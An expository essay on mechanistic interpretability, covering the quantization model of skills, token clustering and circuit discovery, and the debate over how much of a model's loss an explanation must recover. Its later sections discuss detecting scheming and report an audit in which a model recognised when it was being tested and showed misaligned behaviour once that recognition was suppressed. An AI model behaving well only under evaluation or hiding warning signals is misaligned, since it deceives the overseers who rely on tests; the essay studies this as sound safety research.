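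Once a model has learned $n$ skills, the remaining loss scales as $n^{-\alpha}$, so a small $\alpha$ means a long tail of rare skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss should fall with model size at the same rate, so $\alpha$ can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of the Pile and found $\alpha \approx 0.083$ from the six smallest, but the largest didn't fit the curve.

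The table applies the formula with that value. The second column counts every skill there is to learn. For illustration, the other two columns assume a model that has learned 100,000 skills. They give the share of that model's improvement over a model with no skills.

| Skills explained | Share of everything learnable | Share of the model's improvement | Points per extra skill |
|---|---|---|---|
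| 10 | 22% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 35% | 55% | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 46% | 73% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 56% | 88% | 0.0016 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 100% | 0.00014 |

If each skill took a week to explain, the first 100 would take about two years and cover 55% of the model's improvement. The next 18 percentage points would take another 17 years. At any point on the curve, halving the loss still to be removed takes roughly 4,200 times as many skills.

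These figures depend on the assumptions and are sensitive to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.24$, the first 100 skills would cover 75% of the same model's improvement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss falls as models get bigger but usually underestimates how fast it falls as they train for longer. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

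### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for the skills in a real model by comparing tokens' gradients. A token's gradient measures how its loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. If the model uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, measured the angle between every pair, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens with similar gradients.

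Because the method takes a lot of computation, they ran it only on the smallest of their Pythia models, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding tables, and on only 10,000 tokens. They set the algorithm to produce 400 groups, many but not all of which were coherent. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, usually for a consistent reason. Some were more abstract. One contained continuations of numerical sequences, so its tokens were many different numbers. Another contained predictions of line breaks in text that wraps at a fixed width.

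If the theory is right, group sizes should also follow a power law. The measured $\alpha$ of 0.083 implies that group size falls with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. The two slopes correspond to the 55% and 75% above.

This list of skills is limited because Michaud and colleagues clustered only tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. In the bakery passage, these might include "of" after "capital" and the last piece of "Okafor", but probably not "loaves" or "grandmother", where knowing the topic improves a guess without making it certain. Language models make many such intermediate predictions. In the Pythia models, losses near zero are the most common, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses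 of about 3.5 to 7 nats.

### Tokens that need several skills

Grouping each token under one skill also assumes that only one skill helps with it. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics here. A token is monogenic if its prediction depends on a single skill, and polygenic if several skills each improve it somewhat. "Capital" after "Reykjavik, the" is plausibly polygenic. Knowing that a noun or adjective follows "the" might lower its loss from 9 nats to 6, knowing that a phrase after a place name often describes the place might lower it to 3, and knowing that Reykjavik is a capital might lower it to 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

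When the researchers followed individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They conclude that most tokens are polygenic if their theory is right. They add that learning may not be discrete at all, and that some of the sharp drops may be noise, because they had only one training run for each size.

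Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found a way to put one token in several groups. They split each training step into movements along separate directions in the space of the model's weights and calculated how much each movement changed the loss on each token $x$. To a first approximation,

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

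where $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$ and each $b$ is one direction. The directions are the ones in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training. For each direction, the researchers grouped the tokens whose losses changed at similar times.

They first tested this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, and grouping by direction also picked out the skill of carrying a digit, which applies across positions. They also report interpretable groups in an English language model, with sudden improvements that the smooth average loss had hidden. When many tokens improve together along one direction, it suggests that the model has learned something they share, but not what it computes.

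### Automatic lists of behaviours

Marks and colleagues combined Michaud and colleagues' clustering with their own circuit search. They grouped Pythia-70M's predictions on a large part of the Pile by gradients or by the activity of sparse autoencoder latents. For each group, they looked for the latents whose removal most changed the loss. This produced thousands of circuits with almost no human input, for behaviours such as predicting "to" before a verb or the comma in a date.

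A group of predictions often involved more than one mechanism. In the group that predicts "to", one latent promotes it after words that can take an infinitive, such as "asked", and another promotes it after the object of a verb, as in "he would like Britain to". The group that continues sequences relies on a general succession latent and several narrow copying latents that respond to patterns such as "A3" followed later by another "A".

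Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, built their list differently. They made many small random changes to the weights of one attention head at a time in Pythia-14M, and measured how closely changes in the loss on each token tracked changes in the model's overall loss. This gives each token a profile with one number per head, and tokens that the model handles in similar ways should have similar profiles.

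They found 510 groups in 780,000 tokens from 13 types of text. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. An opening bracket in a function call falls into a different group from one in a list of options. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject share a group. About half of the 510 groups matched a sparse autoencoder latent from Pythia-70M, so two very different methods found some of the same patterns.

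Nobody appears to have measured how much of the loss either list covers. Marks and colleagues call evaluating their groups and circuits an important open problem. Gordon and colleagues' method rejects groups that aren't well separated from their surroundings, so it leaves out many tokens by design. They found that the dense central mass of tokens didn't separate well, and that the interpretable groups lay around its edge. If ordinary prose, such as most of the bakery passage, sits mainly in that central mass, 510 readable groups could still cover only a small share of the loss.

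Measuring coverage would also require a method for picking a circuit for each new token before the answer is known. Without one, the list would have the same flaw as Nguyen's n-gram rules, where the best rule is chosen after the model's prediction is known. Running all the circuits at once would avoid the choice, but thousands of circuits might include nearly everything in the model, and the test would then recover almost all of the loss without showing that the descriptions are right.

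### Many small mechanisms or a few general ones

The predictions that no known mechanism covers may come from thousands of small, separate mechanisms that researchers would have to explain one by one. They may instead come from far fewer general mechanisms, which seem numerous because researchers describe each one by its effects in particular contexts. The evidence so far doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, and most of it comes from models other than GPT-2 small.

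The mixed groups that Marks and colleagues found suggest that there are many small mechanisms, since even a narrow behaviour like predicting "to" had two causes. The sudden improvements that Kangaslahti and colleagues found beneath a smooth loss curve also suggest this. Gordon and colleagues' groups from Pythia-14M remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they aren't quirks of one small model. However, separate groups of tokens don't necessarily have separate mechanisms, because one general mechanism could respond differently to function calls and multiple-choice options.

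When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found fewer groups, between 241 and 358, though one would expect more if bigger models mainly add skills. They think the method may work less well at larger sizes, for example because its random sampling is harder there, so the lower count isn't strong evidence for a few general mechanisms.

Better evidence for general mechanisms comes from cases where one description replaced several. In GPT-2 small, for example, copy suppression replaced separate descriptions of two kinds of head. Marks and colleagues also found that Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B use mostly the same parts to match a verb to its subject across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees") and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). These parts overlapped less with those used for two other kinds of agreement, including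 the simplest, in which the verb directly follows its subject.

The evidence of generality from Baker and colleagues' two-layer model is weaker. One pattern of response across the heads accounts for 95% of the variation between tokens in the first layer and 99% in the second, but this may not mean that a single mechanism dominates. In later work on Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues treat the largest pattern as something nearly all tokens share and remove it before looking for groups.

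Bigger models could also have lower losses without having more skills. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference. A model has to represent many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the width. GPT-2 XL is about twice as wide as GPT-2 small, so its interference loss would be about half as large. Liu also argues that layers reduce error mainly by averaging, as combining independent estimates does. If so, some of GPT-2 small's performance comes from many parts each slightly improving the same guess, and a list of skills would not include it.

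Which predictions no known mechanism covers may depend on the text as much as on the model. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes natural data using percolation theory, the physics of how random links form clusters. In its account, a dataset forms either one dominant smooth structure, which larger models approximate better, or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which a model learns one at a time. The quantization model fits the second case.

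In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) let skills build on one another, unlike the original quantization model. In their theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, and inversely proportional to how often examples require it. For example, $x^8$ might be hard for a network to learn directly but easy once it can square a number. They suggest that in language a few widely used skills, such as recognising a noun phrase, support a rapidly growing number of rarer ones, such as finding a particular kind of bug in code. If so, the number of mechanisms depends on whether we count only the shared skills or every combination of them.

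In one experiment by Minniti and colleagues, a network learned pairs of logical functions in which the second function could reuse the result of the first. When the second function appeared 1.1 times as often as the first in the training examples, the network learned the first function first, as if building on it. When the second appeared five times as often, the network mostly learned it first, as a direct shortcut. The functions were the same in both cases, so their relative frequency determined whether the network learned a reusable part or separate ones. Minniti and colleagues tested their ideas only on such logical tasks and on a transformer that turns numerals into English number names. If the same effect occurs on web text, GPT-2 small would have shortcuts for very common phrases and more general mechanisms for rarer ones.

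## How large a share would count as understanding the model?

Researchers haven't agreed on what percentage of a language model's loss an explanation must account for to count as understanding the model. The argument for a very high bar is that GPT-2 small already recovers nearly as much loss as far stronger models, so someone could explain most of a strong model's loss without explaining any of what makes it strong. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument. It is a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong in which Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discussed the field's prospects with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, two sceptics from Redwood Research.

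### Guesses about induction heads

One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". This participant preferred to measure the proportion of what is going on that an explanation captures, and guessed under 1% for induction. Another participant thought that was far too low and asked about a more concrete test, which replaces the heads with a short program that does strict induction and compares the loss with the loss after mean ablation. The guess for that test was 10 to 20%, which seemed about right to a participant who knew Redwood's causal scrubbing results.

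Neither figure is a measurement or refers to a particular model. Researchers measured higher scores for the simple account of induction in a two-layer model (35% on selected tokens and 28% on all tokens), but their experiments restricted only what the heads read and left their weights unchanged. A program would also have to get the computation right, so 10 to 20% is believable for such a model.

The same hypothesis could score 15% on one measure and under 1% on another if the second counts training compute, which the sceptics prefer elsewhere in the dialogue. The early part of an improvement takes little compute to learn, as with Thomas's current-token predictor. If a head's usefulness builds up similarly, recovering 15% of it could correspond to a tiny share of the training that shaped the head. This explanation is a conjecture, since the participant didn't define the second measure.

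The participants had the same disagreement about "French neurons", which activate on French text. A model has several of them, and they can't all do the same thing, so the label "French" probably misses much of what each one contributes. One participant suggested predicting a neuron's value from its description and subtracting the prediction from the real value. If the remainder still helps the model, the description is incomplete. The other side agreed that the details were messy, but thought such neurons at least showed that the model has some understandable structure.

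### The argument for 99%

Most of the drop in loss from a crude baseline comes from things that small models also know, such as common phrases and basic syntax. One participant therefore said that, measured from a mean-ablation baseline, GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's drop in loss might cover only abilities that GPT-2 small also has, and everything that concerns safety researchers might be in the other 10%.

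Another participant proposed scoring explanations on the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. The reply was that this only rescales the same number. If an explanation recovers a share $r$ of the strong model's loss from the usual baseline, the share of the gap between the two models that it closes is

$$r' = 1 - (1-r)\,\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{strong}}}{L_{\text{weak}} - L_{\text{strong}}}$$

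In the GPT-2 family, for example, GPT-2 XL (2.54 nats) can serve as the strong model, GPT-2 small (3.12 nats) as the weak one, and a uniform guess as the baseline. The fraction is 8.28/0.58, or about 14, so each percentage point missing on the usual scale equals about 14 points of the gap between the two models. The last column converts the losses using the rough compute curve drawn from the four GPT-2 models.

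| Loss of GPT-2 XL recovered | Resulting loss (nats) | Share of the gap from GPT-2 small to XL | Share of XL's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.37 | −43% | about 3% |
| 95% | 2.95 | 29% | 15% |
| 98% | 2.71 | 71% | 42% |
| 99% | 2.62 | 86% | 64% |

An explanation that accounted for 90% of GPT-2 XL's loss would predict text worse than GPT-2 small does. Greenblatt put the bar for large models at about 99%, based on what he called napkin math. In the dialogue, the reasoning is that an explanation of GPT-4 below about 98%, measured from a unigram or bigram baseline, would predict no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. The speaker added that the numbers needed checking.

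That 98% may be too strict. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published comparable web-text losses for the two models, but if a bigram table has a loss of 5.7 nats and GPT-4 a loss of 2.0, the 98% figure implies a gap of only 0.07 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is about half the gap between GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, and XL is only twice as big as large, whereas GPT-4 probably took far more than twice the compute of GPT-3.5. Even though loss falls more slowly in bigger models, the real gap could easily be 0.2 nats, which would put the threshold near 95%. The argument would still hold, because an explanation at 90% would still be worse than GPT-3.5.

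### Too coarse and too fine

The essay *Dmitry's Koan* addresses the same problem and argues that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision.

Simple n-gram counts over sequences of up to three or four tokens, including the predicted one, recover most of the loss reduction that an 80-billion-parameter model achieves over an untrained network. But such an n-gram model has a higher loss than GPT-1, GPT-2's predecessor, or even a much smaller transformer. Similarly, Thomas's predictor, which uses only the current token, recovers about 61% of GPT-2 XL's improvement over a uniform guess, but its loss is 2.6 nats higher than GPT-2 small's.

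The essay also explains why 100% is the wrong target. Training data is noisy and finite, training involves random choices, and a network can only approximate the tidy function it has learned. A network that needs a tenth of its parameters to recognise handwritten digits can use the rest to memorise confusing examples one at a time. Each memorised example lowers the training loss, but no useful explanation could list them all. Scoring on new text doesn't fully remove the effect of memorisation. If a few dozen fans post the same quotation from an obscure story, it will probably turn up in both the training and the test text, and a circuit that memorises it will lower the loss on both.

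The essay proposes choosing a loss level, finding a weaker version of the same model at that level, such as an earlier training checkpoint, and repeating the experiment on it. This would help with the problem the sceptics raised, because a circuit that already works fully in a much weaker checkpoint is unlikely to explain what the model learned afterwards. OpenAI released only the finished weights of GPT-2 small, so researchers would have to use a retrained copy with saved checkpoints.

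### If the gap is in a few places

In reply to the 99% argument, one participant said that most of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. The participant cited the quantization model, in which bigger models have more separate skills, but noted that its evidence came from much smaller models. That evidence is also mixed, because the loss on most tokens in the Pythia models fell at several model sizes rather than one.

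Even if the reply is right, it doesn't justify accepting a lower average share across all tokens. Suppose the stronger model's average loss is 0.2 nats lower because it does 4 nats better on 5% of tokens and equally well on the rest. An explanation could recover 95% of the loss and miss all of those tokens. Researchers would have to find them and measure the explanation there.

The participants discussed doing this with a task that small models can't do, such as hard questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. They would look for a circuit that keeps 80% of the large model's advantage when everything outside the circuit is resampled. The sceptics expected this to fail. The other side pointed out that a large enough circuit must succeed, so the question is whether a small one can, and they worried that the relevant facts would be spread over many MLP layers. Both sides agreed that a small circuit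 is not an explanation until someone can say what its parts do.

Greenblatt gave a similar example from programming. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation of GPT-4 that reached 40% would be impressive. He expected this to be about as hard as exceeding 98% on web text, because solving the problems uses so much of the model.

### If the ablation does the damage

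Another reply was that the test itself causes part of the missing performance. Replacing a head's output with an average changes the scale of the residual stream, and hence the layer normalisation. A head may also partly cancel another head's output, so replacing one leaves the other's output uncorrected. A sceptic asked why anyone should assume the test is at fault when it is simpler to suppose that the explanation is wrong.

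Li and Janson later found that such damage can be large, with mean ablation typically doing three times as much harm as ablation with the best constant. If two thirds of an explanation's error came from the ablation method, an explanation of GPT-2 XL that scored 95% would score about 98.3% after correction. On the rough GPT-2 curve, that would raise its compute-equivalent from 15% to nearly half. An explanation at 80% would still reach only 93%, the level of GPT-2 small. The threefold ratio also comes from removing single components on one narrow task, so it may not hold for a whole explanation.

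The sceptics were open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a linear function on top of it, before measuring the loss. Retraining would repair the mismatch, but the rest of the model could also relearn whatever the explanation had left out. Researchers would therefore need to compare the result with the same retraining around an empty explanation.

### What a partial account is good for

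A partial account can be useful without meeting any threshold. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That improvement did not require explaining 99% of an induction head.

How useful a partial account is depends on its purpose. To find one clear case of scheming, where a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other goals, researchers need to understand only the parts involved, and the dialogue suggests that good interpretability could produce inputs that make a scheming model reveal itself. Ruling scheming out is much harder, since it could be hidden in any part nobody has explained. One participant thought a safety case based on listing every feature would need something like 99.9%. The sceptical side argued that even a complete translation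 of the model into a huge readable program might not be enough, because the program's parts could interact in ways nobody foresaw.

Greenblatt listed several ways interpretability might help without reaching 99%, and raised a concern about each. Researchers could explain only the parts relevant to safety, but those parts probably can't be understood without the others. They could look for warning signs in a decomposition they don't fully understand, but there is no particular reason to expect the dangerous behaviour to show up there rather than in the unexplained remainder.

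In the discussion under the dialogue, Sam Marks, lead author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave the example of trying to detect when a model takes a statement to be true. A classifier trained on labelled examples might learn to detect "humans believe this" instead, if the two agree on every example. Rough knowledge of the model could let us tell them apart, for instance if one candidate feature depends on features for social reasoning and the other doesn't. Greenblatt replied that researchers might instead find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear line between them. Marks's plan needs much less than a full explanation, but the few relevant features must be easy to recognise.

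Participants also discussed whether 99% is possible. Rohin Shah wrote that circuits that recover 99% of the loss have to include a large fraction of the model, and guessed that the models themselves are messy. John Wentworth thought that the methods were primitive and that researchers should keep working on the remainder, as other scientists do. Shah doubted that practical benefits require 99%.

### Complete reverse engineering as a goal

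In 2025, Nanda's team publicly stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal. His own hopes had already shifted from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", according to a summary of his July interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the team's reasons. Models spread concepts across neurons and layers in overlapping ways, sparse autoencoders leave persistent errors, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Newer systems also generate long chains of text and use tools, so explaining a single next-token prediction accounts for less of what they do. The team considers the ambitious goal one bet among several and doesn't claim that it is impossible.

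Its best example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They understood very little of the model, but that was enough to show that the tests were misleading. The 8% figure is less certain because the subtraction may have had side effects, which the team calls a core difficulty with this kind of work.

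The team also rejects approximation error as a measure of progress. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on that measure but couldn't say what a lower but non-zero error meant. It learned more by testing predictions. One was that classifiers built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The team doesn't recommend GPT-2 small for most new projects, because the model's quirks may not carry over to current models.

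*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal view by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, appeared at about the same time and makes the best case for the ambitious goal. It compares understanding a model to using a debugger, which can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong, whereas printing out values reveals only a little at a time. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working on the next model without warning. On this view, the pragmatic methods are likely to fail at some point, and we would need to understand the model to know when.

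The essay also defends measuring progress by loss. It proposes replacing activations with values predicted from written explanations, or applying causal scrubbing, and checking that the model's performance doesn't fall. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, and the author sees this as a reason to work towards them. As evidence of progress, the essay cites models trained to have few connections. In those models, circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain behaviours roughly as complex as the Mary-and-John task. The GPT-2 small circuit for that task has 26 heads of 64 channels each. However, these are new models built to be readable, and parts chosen at random from them are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

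A commenter objected that no person could hold all the detail a model contains, and that answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the goal is only a more robust answer than other methods give, the commenter didn't see why it should count as ambitious. Another commenter defended the goal, arguing that pragmatic methods look for a warning signal and then select against it, which encourages models to hide the signal, whereas understanding the cause would let developers correct it directly. This commenter had in mind ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, while Google DeepMind's team particularly values work that brings benefits in two to five years.

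*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the team's position, adds that interpretability methods take more resources than simple alternatives such as prompting. If researchers judge both only by task results, the work that survives will be whatever beat the alternatives, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a fair criticism of using tasks alone, but loss recovered has the opposite weakness, since a high score can come entirely from things a small model knows.

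*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 as a goal. Greenblatt had named a similar target in 2023. He said he would be "super impressed" if people could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium so well that replacing all of them would leave a model as good as GPT-2 small. That would mean recovering about 96% of GPT-2 medium's improvement in loss over a uniform guess, well below the 99% he set for large models.
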